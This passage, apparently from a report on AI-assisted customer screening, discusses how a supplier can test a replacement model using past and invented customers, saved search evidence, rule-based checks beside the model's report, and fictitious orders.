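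Testing before the switch is faster. The developer can run the old and new models on the same set of past customers, plus invented customers who should fail screening. At the study's price of $0.10 per customer for Gemini's part of the work, running 200 customers through a model costs about $20. Building the set and keeping it correct cost more. Unlike the harmfulness of a saved chatbot reply, a researcher's affiliation can change within a month, so someone has to verify the answers again before each test.

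Saving the search results with each report would solve part of this problem. The developer could then give the new model last year's evidence and see whether it reached the same verdict. That would separate changes in the model's judgment from changes in what is on the web. It would not show whether the new model searches less thoroughly, so part of the test would still need live searches.

The supplier can also use fixed rules for some questions, such as whether an email domain matches the institution's official one, and show the reviewer the raw result next to the model's report. If the two conflict, the reviewer has a reason to spend more than a minute on that customer. Occasionally sending fictitious orders through the normal queue would test the model and the reviewer together.
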